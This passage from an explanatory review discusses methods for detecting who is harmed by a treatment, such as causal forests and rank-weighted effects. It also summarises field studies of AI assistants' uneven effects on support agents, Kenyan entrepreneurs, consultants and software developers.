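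*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues, 2021) tests only the ranking. To look for harm, the company would rank workers from the lowest predicted effect to the highest, then compare the measured effect among the lowest-ranked workers with the overall average of 2.4. The effect is -2.5 in the lowest fifth, 4.9 points below the average, and 0.25 in the lowest two-fifths, 2.15 points below. The gap shrinks to 1.07 points for the lowest three-fifths, 0.4 for the lowest four-fifths, and zero for everyone. Counted as negative numbers, the five gaps have a mean of about -1.7, which is a rank-weighted average treatment effect. A useless ranking would give roughly zero.

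This measure gives every gap equal weight, which makes it sensitive to a small group with a large effect. Another version gives more weight to the gaps for larger shares of people, and is better at detecting modest differences spread across many people. The method works for any ranking, so the company could also rank workers by loneliness alone and check whether the forest's ranking does better. If it doesn't, a short questionnaire about loneliness is the better tool.

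All of these tests limit false alarms by replacing dozens of subgroup comparisons with one or a few. Their results depend somewhat on how the data is split in half, so Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the split many times and report the median.

### Where the estimates go wrong

A forest can sort people only by what researchers measured. If the company had not asked about loneliness, the forest would have estimated an effect of zero on less skilled workers and +4 on the rest, with no sign of harm.

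Small groups are hard to detect even when researchers measure the right things. Suppose the harmed workers are only 2% of the 4,000, or 80 people. A subsample of 2,000 contains about 40 of them, of whom about 20 are in the half used to estimate effects. If each leaf must hold at least 50 people, the 20 share a leaf with at least 30 others. With 30 others, the leaf's estimate is (20 × -6 + 30 × 4) / 50 = 0. Smaller leaves would reduce the bias but make the estimates noisier.

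Wager and Athey warn that forests can "fill the valleys and flatten the peaks" of the true effects, especially near the edge of the data. The loneliest and least skilled people are near that edge. In a simulation with 10,000 people and an effect that rose sharply in one corner, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time when the forest was given two characteristics, but only 73% when it was given eight. The intervals were about the right width for random error, but bias had shifted many of them away from the true effect.

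Because forests can flatten differences in effects, it is risky to conclude from one that nobody loses. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) analyses a randomised trial of 23,549 unemployment claimants, some of whom had to meet a job coach. Selection for the programme raised annual wages by an estimated 1,153 dollars on average (confidence interval 166 to 2,141). A causal forest predicted a gain for every claimant, and Li and colleagues conclude that all participants benefited. The predictions can't support that conclusion, because each is an average for people who are alike on six characteristics, such as age and earlier wages. Li and colleagues also fitted a separate forest to each week's few hundred claimants and averaged the predictions across weeks, which could easily have smoothed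 away a small group that lost.

Without randomisation, confounding is also a problem. The residuals correct for measured characteristics that affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome, but not for unmeasured ones, such as the motivation of the pupils who opted in to the advanced English classes. Bajwa and colleagues dropped pupils whose predicted chance of enrolling was below 2% or above 98%, because hardly any comparable pupils had made the opposite choice. Their forest predicted little gain for pupils with very low earlier scores and the largest gains for those around or slightly above the average. But the estimated average effect was 0.064 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from -0.074 to 0.201. Since even the average effect could be zero, the predicted differences between pupils need testing in another study before they can justify steering pupils towards or away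 from a class.

### Seeing what drives a forest

Nobody can read all 2,000 trees, so standard software ranks characteristics by how often and how early the trees split on them. Patinier and colleagues point out that these rankings can favour characteristics with many possible values, such as age, and understate the importance of those with only two, such as whether someone lives alone.

Patinier and colleagues instead divide the variation in estimated effects into contributions from single characteristics and from pairs. In the company's trial, a perfect version of this method would attribute two-sevenths of the variation to loneliness, two-sevenths to skill, and three-sevenths to the combination, so the company would know to look at the two together. They also apply the method to an American survey experiment that asked some people whether the government spends too much on "welfare" and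 others whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". The second wording cut the share who answered "too much" from 48% to 11%. Political views accounted for 52% of the variation in the estimated effect, party identification for 23% and years of education for 7%. The method gives no measure of uncertainty, and Patinier and colleagues warn that it may produce spurious findings in small datasets.

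In data from people who chose their own treatment, a tree may split on a characteristic because it changes the effect or because it is a confounder. Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Splitting the Difference*, illustrate the problem with six people and a treatment that affects none of them:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
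| First trait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second trait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The treated people average 7/6 and the others 5/6, so the treatment appears to add a third of a point, but only because people with the first trait have better outcomes and are treated more often. Splitting on that trait gives the correct effect of zero on both sides. But Wager and Athey's original method chooses splits where the estimated effects differ, so it splits on the second trait instead. It then estimates an effect of 0.5 for persons 1 to 4 and zero for persons 5 and 6, although the true effect is zero in both groups.

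Ihlo and Behr give each split two scores, one for the difference in effect between the two sides and one for how far the split changes the overall estimate. Here the first trait scores 0 for the difference and 0.11 for the change, while the second scores 0.06 and 0. Their method chooses the split with the highest single score, so it splits on the first trait and labels the split as a correction for confounding. In simulations, the method predicted effects about as accurately as existing methods, and often more accurately. It assumes that researchers have measured every confounder, which is rarely a safe assumption when people choose whether to use a chatbot.

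### Causal forests in studies of AI assistants

Causal forests are well established in business research but still appear to be rare in trials of AI assistants. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) lists business applications ranging from matching patients with surgeons to reducing returns of online purchases. One example from trials of AI assistants is *The As-If Machine* (2026), which reports experiments where people wrote stories with an AI tool meant to make distant policy risks feel close. In a comparison of the tool with a placebo among 644 people, the forest's inputs included age, income, ideology and attitudes to AI. A one-standard-deviation difference in attitudes to AI was associated with a 0.09 difference in the tool's effect on one outcome, with a confidence interval from -0.08 to 0.26. The paper describes these analyses as exploratory, and 644 people is a small sample for a causal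 forest.

The forest in that comparison also used the length of each person's story, the share of the AI's suggestions they accepted, and the proportion of words that came from the AI. People produce all of these while writing, so the version of the tool they received may have changed them. Using them as inputs risks the same post-treatment bias as sorting people by loneliness at the end of a trial. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) gives a similar warning about causal forests that use every available variable as a control, because the treatment may work through some of them.

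The mistake is easy to make because the most informative variables are often measured after treatment begins. Athey and colleagues encountered this problem when they used census data on 334,535 mothers to estimate how having a third child affects whether a mother works. The effect seemed to be concentrated among mothers whose husbands earned less. But the census recorded the husband's income after the third child was born, and a husband may earn more because his wife has stopped working. In a chatbot trial, the number of messages each person sends poses the same problem. A forest can safely use how much people used chatbots before the trial, but their use during the trial should be treated as an outcome.

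## Field studies of customer support workers

Customer support is a convenient job for studying who benefits from AI assistants and who is harmed, because companies already record how long each chat takes, whether it solved the problem and how the customer felt about it. Two large studies, one at an American software company and one at Alibaba, examined assistants that suggest text a worker can send, edit or ignore.

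### A staggered rollout at a software company

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a company that sells business software to small American firms. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions about topics like payroll and taxes in chats that last about 40 minutes. The company introduced the assistant mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 worked with the assistant at some point.

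Agents got access to the assistant at different times, so researchers can use those still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose Ana gets the assistant in November and Luis gets it in January. Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved issues an hour, while Luis goes from 1.8 to 2.0. Luis's improvement can't come from the assistant, but may come from experience or an easier season. If Ana would also have improved by 0.2 without the assistant, its effect on her is 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3 issues an hour. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

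The method would fail if managers had given early access to agents who were about to improve anyway. But much of the timing depended on logistics. Every agent needed a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the contract capped the number of users. Managers also split teams across sessions so that each team could keep answering customers.

Agents who got the assistant were already more productive than the rest, so a simple comparison between the groups would overstate its effect. They resolved 2.5 issues an hour with the assistant and 2.0 before they got it, while agents who never had it resolved 1.7. After adjusting for that earlier difference, the month and the location, the estimated effect is 0.47 issues an hour. The estimate falls to 0.37 when each agent's own earlier record is the baseline, and to 0.30, the 15% average gain, after adjusting for the usual improvement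 with experience.

A staggered rollout can also mislead because Ana, who already has the assistant, may be part of the comparison group for Luis by January. If her gain from the assistant is still growing, subtracting her improvement from his will understate the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several methods that avoid this problem and got similar results. They also had data from a pilot in which the company randomly chose about half of some 50 agents to get the assistant. The effects were similar, but the records did not show which agents were in the control group. The researchers therefore compared the chosen agents with all other agents, which lost most of the benefit of randomisation.

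The average gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents completed about 15% more of them an hour, partly by handling more chats at the same time. Customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved did not change significantly.

### Large gains for novices, small losses for experts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored agents' skill on their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months, and divided them into fifths. After getting the assistant, the least skilled fifth resolved 0.5 more issues an hour, a gain of 36%. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change. They took on slightly more chats an hour, but resolved a slightly smaller share and received slightly lower satisfaction scores.

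The results by experience were similar. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolved issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing and did slightly worse on both measures of quality. The analysis by skill adjusted for experience, and the analysis by experience adjusted for skill, so each seems to matter separately.

New agents started at about 1.8 resolved issues an hour. Those without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. A third group, who got the assistant in their fifth month, improved at the same rate as agents without it until then and faster afterwards. This makes it less likely that the agents who had it from the start were just better recruits.

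The often-quoted gains of 14% overall and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers come from the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The later version gives 15% and about 30%.

Regression to the mean could produce part of the pattern by skill, since some agents in the top fifth will have just had three lucky months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting resolved issues per hour for agents of low, middle and high skill. All three groups improved after getting the assistant, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered the best agents' results. The check does not cover resolution rates or satisfaction, the measures on which the best agents did worse. Regression to the mean is less of a concern in the results by experience, because luck does not affect how long an agent has been in the job, and the quality of the most experienced agents' work also fell.

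### Does the assistant pass on what strong agents know?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spreads the habits of strong agents to weaker ones. Its developer built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. For instance, strong agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, and a model can learn to suggest this even if nobody has written it down as a rule. This would explain why the best agents gain little, since the assistant suggests what they already do.

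The most direct evidence that agents learned from the assistant comes from times when it stopped working. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and nearly every chat went without suggestions. During such outages, agents' chats were an estimated 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant, which suggests they had not only been copying it. The improvement was small when an outage came a month after an agent got access and larger after three months, which is consistent with gradual learning. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

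Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, and customers may have asked different kinds of questions during an outage. The outage data also record only how long chats lasted, so although agents stayed fast without the assistant, they may not have solved as many problems.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how similar high-skilled and low-skilled agents' messages were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Without the assistant, the similarity was steady at 0.55. With the assistant, it rose to 0.61, and low-skilled agents' writing changed the most. This fits with weaker agents coming to write more like stronger ones, although a change in what customers asked about could also have altered the text.

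The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where it cut chat length by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Agents already know how to handle common questions, and the model has few examples of very rare ones. Among topics that were equally common overall, each agent gained more on those they had personally seen least, which suggests that the assistant makes up for missing experience.

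Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, while those who followed the fewest gained 10%. But agents may follow suggestions more when the suggestions suit them, so following them may not have caused the difference. The assistant also improved agents' English, especially in the Philippines, so some of the gain may come from clearer writing rather than better diagnosis of faults.

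### The randomised experiment at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues studied shorter, more routine work. Agents on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao deal with refunds, exchanges and delivery fees in chats that average just under eight minutes, and they usually handle two or three at once. All 5,940 agents in the experiment had been in the job for less than a year, most for four or five months. Over four weeks in January and February 2024, they handled 2.56 million chats and received about 390,000 customer ratings. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models and gave suggestions only in the opening part of a chat.

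Alibaba chose at random who got the assistant. This table shows the average effects of access and of use, meaning suggestions in every chat instead of none:

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | -8.2% | -32.3% |
| Length of chat | -1.1% | -4.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Dissatisfied customers (rating of 1 or 2) | -1.2 points | -5.4 points |
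| Customers who return with the same problem within three days | 0 | 0 |

Customers were happier, but just as many had to contact support again. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change what agents could offer. It helped agents explain the situation quickly and politely, but those without the authority to approve a refund still could not approve one.

The effects of access varied widely when Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the month before the experiment. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant:

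| Agents by earlier rating | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating | Dissatisfied customers | Repeat contact within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | -6.6% | -5.9% | +0.81 | -21.5 points | 0.0 points* |
| Second | -11.0% | -1.6%* | +0.19 | -5.1 points | -0.1 points* |
| Third | -11.5% | -2.3% | +0.08 | -2.1 points | -0.2 points* |
| Fourth | -7.4% | +0.3%* | -0.02* | +0.7 points* | -0.3 points* |
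| Highest fifth | -4.0% | +1.3%* | -0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

The lowest-rated agents improved most, while the highest-rated agents got lower ratings, more dissatisfied customers and more repeat contacts. A ceiling on the rating scale could explain a smaller gain for the top group, but not a decline.

### How much of the pattern is regression to the mean?

There is reason to doubt the size of the differences in ratings. The estimated effects are close to the simple before-and-after changes among the agents who got the assistant:

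| | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating among agents with the assistant | +0.80 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.03 | -0.16 |
| Estimated effect of access | +0.81 | +0.19 | +0.08 | -0.02 | -0.28 |

Agents received roughly 40 ratings each in the month that determined their group, so few that luck alone would typically put an agent's average off by about 0.3 points. Low-rated agents' averages should therefore have risen somewhat without any assistant, and high-rated agents' averages should have fallen. Comparing agents with and without the assistant within the same fifth would remove this problem, but the regression that Ni and colleagues report adjusts for each agent and each day, and lists no separate change over time for each fifth. If the regression included no such term, it subtracted the average change among all control agents, and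 the results still include the rise at the bottom and the fall at the top.

The estimated effects of using suggestions also look too large. Using them in every chat would raise the average rating of the lowest fifth of agents by 2.14 points, from 2.18 to about 4.3, which is above the best agents' initial 4.0. The best agents would lose 1.5 points and fall to about 2.5.

Some of the evidence is less open to this objection. Ni and colleagues report that their results also hold when they group agents by other measures, such as speed, which a rebound in ratings would not explain. The increase in repeat contacts among top-rated agents is also less open to it, because agents were not grouped by repeat contacts. However, that increase was under one percentage point and was the only significant result for repeat contacts among the five groups, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that top-rated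 agents did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much worse they did.

### Disrupted work or too much trust?

Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted the way top-rated agents divided their time between customers. They measured how long an agent spent away from a chat, from when the agent messaged a different customer until the agent returned. Using the assistant increased this time by 24% among top-rated agents. It reduced the time significantly in three of the four other groups and did not increase it in the fourth.

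Top-rated agents took 15.5% longer to respond while carrying out a solution and 17.4% longer while confirming that it had worked, but they were not significantly slower in the opening part of the chat, where the assistant gives its suggestions. The share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later returns did not rise significantly. Customers who return that quickly may well have felt abandoned halfway through the chat.

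This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Alibaba did not randomly assign how agents divided their attention, and the increases in overall time away and in response time during the solution stage are significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual. When top-rated agents left a chat, they moved to the opening part of another one half the time. The proportion was about the same or higher in every other group, so it is not good evidence that the assistant led top-rated agents to start on new customers too soon.

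Ni and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance on the assistant, the obvious alternative explanation. Top-rated agents used suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated. In a survey of 834 agents five months later, 62% of high performers called the suggestions helpful, compared with 71% of low performers. Top-rated agents also don't seem to have lost time checking the assistant's work. They took 6.4 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion, while the lowest-rated agents took 7.7.

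Worse suggestions don't explain the loss either, because the assistant's diagnosis matched the agent's final record of the problem about equally often in all five groups. Top-rated agents' light use of the assistant makes over-reliance an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't show that they were good at spotting bad advice. They accepted 15.5% of the suggestions that didn't match the final record, only slightly less than the 19.7% they accepted of those that did.

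### What the two studies mean by harm to experts

The two studies define experts differently. At the software company, some experts had been in the job for more than a year, and the skill score combined speed, resolution rate and satisfaction. Alibaba's top performers were newcomers whom customers liked, so its experiment doesn't show how AI assistants affect veterans, although its design gives stronger evidence of average effects.

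The likely reasons for the loss also differ. The software company's best agents followed suggestions about as often as everyone else, and increasingly so over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted these agents, or that they may have accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Over-reliance is a reasonable explanation for their loss, but a poor one for the loss among agents at Alibaba who ignored most of what the assistant offered.

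In both cases, the measured harm affects customers first. It may later lower agents' pay, since managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and those bonuses depended on targets such as resolution rate. In other respects, agents there seem to have been better off. Customers wrote to them in a friendlier tone and asked for a manager about a quarter less often. Fewer new agents quit, although the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

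A company that measured only speed would have missed the loss in both studies. The software company's best agents handled slightly more chats an hour, and Alibaba's top-rated agents identified problems 4% faster. A customer who gives up and comes back also adds to the number of chats handled. Resolved issues per hour is a better measure, but it can stay almost the same while quality declines. An agent who handles 3 chats an hour and resolves 85% of them solves 2.55 problems an hour. If the agent then handles 3.1 chats an hour but resolves only 82%, the result is 2.54, even though more customers leave without an answer.

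Alibaba's results also show why one measure of quality may not be enough. Average ratings improved but repeat contacts stayed the same, so a company that looked only at ratings would have concluded that its agents were solving more problems.

### Newer studies and newer models

Other support studies also find that inexperienced workers gain the most, although in other kinds of work weaker performers can lose, as weaker Kenyan business owners did. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company switched on the assistant for agents on many different dates. Agents replied 22% faster on average with the assistant, and a brand-new agent replied an estimated 70% faster. Quick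 replies sometimes backfired because customers who had just dealt with an unhelpful chatbot suspected that a fast human agent was another bot. The assistant also did little to improve the mood of customers with repeat complaints, whose problems often lay in the company's operations.

Whether an AI assistant helps or harms an agent may depend on more than skill. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked agents at a meal-delivery company how they felt. An AI assistant improved the mood of agents who worked only on chat, especially newer and weaker ones, but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels, a harm that output figures would not show. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that help with chats changed the standard by which these agents judged the rest of their work.

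Companies can also use AI to train agents. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial services company that gradually introduced a tool to assess call-centre agents and guide their training. A trial at a large technology company gives sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to live calls. Its registration, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, includes plans to measure how effects vary with skill and experience, and what employees learn afterwards.

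The assistants in the two main studies are much older than current models. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Alibaba developed its assistant in 2023. This probably matters for average effects. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models, and found that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. The effect of newer models on the gap between strong and weak agents is harder to predict. The best agents, who gained little from GPT-3, could gain more from a model that knows more than they do. But better suggestions would not necessarily stop an agent from leaving one customer waiting while starting on another.

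Newer systems can also resolve some standard requests without a human agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with such a system on Taobao in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. People stepped in when needed. Service became significantly faster, both in the chats the AI was eligible to handle and in the others, with no material change in quality.

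## Field experiments with business owners, developers and consultants

In customer support, novices gained the most from AI assistants, but in Kenya, an assistant reduced the earnings of business owners who were already doing badly. One possible reason is that business advice is harder to judge. A support agent can assess a suggested reply in seconds and soon learns from the customer whether it worked, whereas a shopkeeper who asks how to earn more has to choose among several ideas and may not discover a mistake for weeks.

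### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small business owners, recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen 322 got a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. The other 318 got standard business guides as a placebo, in case any offer of help changes how owners behave or what they report.

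Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before random assignment and four in the two months after it. The researchers combined these figures into one index, measured in standard deviations. As they had registered in advance, they compared owners whose earlier performance was above the median with those below it.

| | Effect of access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | -0.06 to +0.16 |
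| Low performers | -0.09 | -0.15 to -0.03 |
| High performers | +0.19 | -0.02 to +0.38 |
| Gap between high and low performers | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The average effect is close to zero because the loss in one half partly offsets the gain in the other: (-0.09 + 0.19) / 2 = +0.05. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% of revenue and profit, a possible gain of over 15%, and a gap of over 0.20 standard deviations between the halves.

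The low performers' loss is smaller than the high performers' gain, but the evidence for it is stronger. Earnings vary much more among successful businesses, so the confidence interval for high performers is over three times as wide as the one for low performers, and it includes zero. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several results at once, the loss and the gap between the two groups were still statistically significant, but the gain was not. Regression to the mean can't explain the loss, because low performers without the assistant had the same chance to rebound.

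Owners' earlier performance only roughly predicted who lost. Otis and colleagues also split owners into two halves by predicted effect, using the method of Chernozhukov and colleagues. The half with the lower predictions lost 0.27 standard deviations on average (interval -0.43 to -0.12), and the other half gained 0.35 (0.14 to 0.56). The share of high performers was 34 percentage points larger in the half that gained, so roughly a third of the owners in the half that lost had been doing well before the experiment.

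### Similar advice, different choices

Low performers might have asked worse questions, received worse advice, or made worse use of the same advice. The researchers had every message, so they could check the questions and the advice directly.

About 90% of low performers and 86% of high performers asked the assistant something. The median low performer sent 9 messages and the median high performer sent 8, and the median owner in both groups received 15 pieces of advice. The mix of topics was also similar. To look for subtler differences, Otis and colleagues converted each owner's messages into 3,072 numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a model to predict from these numbers whether the owner was a low or a high performer. The model was right 49% of the time, compared with 52% for always choosing the larger group. A model that used the assistant's answers did no better.

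Given these checks, a large difference in questions or advice is unlikely, but a small one is still possible because the interval for the first model's accuracy ran from 42% to 58%. Otis and colleagues have also changed their minds about the cause. In a February 2024 draft, they concluded from the same chats that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems.

Their later explanation is that owners given similar advice chose different parts of it to follow. High and low performers both seem to have acted on what they read. Words from the assistant's answers were more likely to appear in an owner's account of recent changes to the business, even after adjusting for the words in the owner's own questions. High performers with the assistant described more specific changes. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a power source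 for blackouts. About 53% of low performers with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 41% of those without it. Both can reduce profit if they don't attract enough customers.

However, the appendix to the published paper shows that 55% of high performers without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising. Low performers with the assistant had only reached the same rate, so discounts and advertising can't be bad choices for every business. They may have suited weak businesses less, or the owners may have carried them out badly. Otis and colleagues didn't measure how much any particular change earned or cost, and the final survey came too soon to show whether advertising paid off later.

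### Consultants and the tasks GPT-4 couldn't do

The Kenyan owners chose what to ask about, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the user from that of the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the researchers set the tasks for 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a practice task without AI, which provided a baseline score, and then worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing good prompts.

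About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. Graders scored the work from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the introduction averaged 5.9. AI users completed more of the steps and worked faster.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that GPT-4 helped both the stronger and the weaker half of consultants, and helped the weaker half more. The evidence for that difference is less solid than the evidence for the average gain, because it comes from comparing AI users' scores on the main task with their own scores on the practice task. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the weaker half's larger improvement. Scores were also more spread out with AI, which is a reason to doubt that GPT-4 made consultants more equal. The standard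 deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the introduction. If GPT-4 had mainly helped weak consultants catch up, the spread should have shrunk, unless people also differed in how well they used it.

The other 373 consultants had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The right brand was chosen by 84% of consultants without AI, 71% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction.

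About 65% of consultants who used GPT-4 were right, compared with 84% of those who worked without it. If we ignore chance differences between the groups, GPT-4 must have led at least 19% of consultants (84% - 65%) to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have found the right one. The upper limit is 35%, the share of AI users who were wrong. Graders who didn't know the correct answer rated AI users' recommendations as more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a client would have had more trouble spotting the error.

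The consultants came from the same firm and the researchers assigned the tasks at random, so the reversal from gain to loss came from the task. People with the same skills can therefore get different results from AI because they do different work. For example, two equally able consultants might each gain 2 points from AI on tasks it does well and lose 3 points on tasks it does badly. If one spends 80% of the week on tasks AI does well, that consultant gains an average of 1.0 point (0.8 × 2 - 0.2 × 3 = +1.0). If the other spends only 40% of the week on them, that consultant loses an average of 1.0 point (0.4 × 2 - 0.6 × 3 = -1.0). Their results could also differ on identical work if only one of them knew when not to use AI.

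The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. Current models are far more capable, and the tasks AI does badly change quickly, so this experiment is a poor guide to which tasks consultants should now do without AI.

### How the results for developers changed

*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three earlier field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers. In these experiments, AI coding assistants raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained more.

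METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, has concentrated on experienced developers working on existing open-source projects. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers didn't notice the slowdown. On average, they overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points (METR, 2026).

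That slowdown belongs to the tools of early 2025. By the time of METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole coding task by themselves. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026. In this table, a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

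| | Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. But METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that the true time savings may be much larger than its estimates.

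### Developers who won't work without AI

METR's main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI would save 1 hour on each of six tasks and 8 hours on each of the other four, or 38 of the 100 hours in total. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, it can measure a saving of only 10%. Random assignment gives a fair estimate for the remaining six tasks, but not for all of the developer's work. The experiment also underestimates the saving if the developers who benefit most don't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,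 which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

Unfinished tasks can also bias the results. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the longest ones, the tasks they finished without AI would be shorter than usual, making AI's benefit look too small. Random assignment can't prevent this, because developers give up on tasks after they learn whether they can use AI. Time records also became less reliable because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

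METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and their poor judgement in early 2025 gives reason to doubt it. The blogger TFD (2026) tested this assumption with METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Before each task was randomly assigned, developers had predicted how long it would take with and without AI. AI cut task time by an estimated 12% on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. Their predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, though much less than their reluctance to give up AI would suggest.

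TFD also estimated the effect for each developer. The largest time saving was 25%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. To allow for the missing data, TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing. If the missing tasks were like those with large predicted savings, and the missing developers were like the one who gained most, the overall saving would be about 20%. This figure is a rough illustration, because TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large savings, including the one-hour cutoff, and gave no confidence intervals. The 25% estimate is also probably too high partly by chance, since it is the largest of 57.

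Comparing developers' work with and without AI may overstate its benefit to someone who has never relied on it. Developers who have lost the habit of coding by hand may now be slower at it than they once were, and this slowdown could make the benefit of AI look larger. One developer in the second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

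METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an interactive chart that a project doesn't need.

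Respondents who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains in value, but people who benefit more have more reason to use it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first experiment. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven people who reported the most extreme gains, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may be unusual. By autumn 2026, METR was examining AI's effect on a whole company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

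### Knowledge, judgement or routine

The idea that assistants help mainly by supplying missing knowledge explains only some of these results. If it were right, the least skilled people should gain the most. The results for support agents and less experienced developers fit, and experienced developers working on existing projects had less to learn from the AI of early 2025. But low performers in Kenya presumably had plenty to learn, and they did worse despite getting much the same advice as everyone else. The idea also doesn't explain harm to experts, because someone who learns nothing from an assistant should be no worse off unless using it has some drawback.

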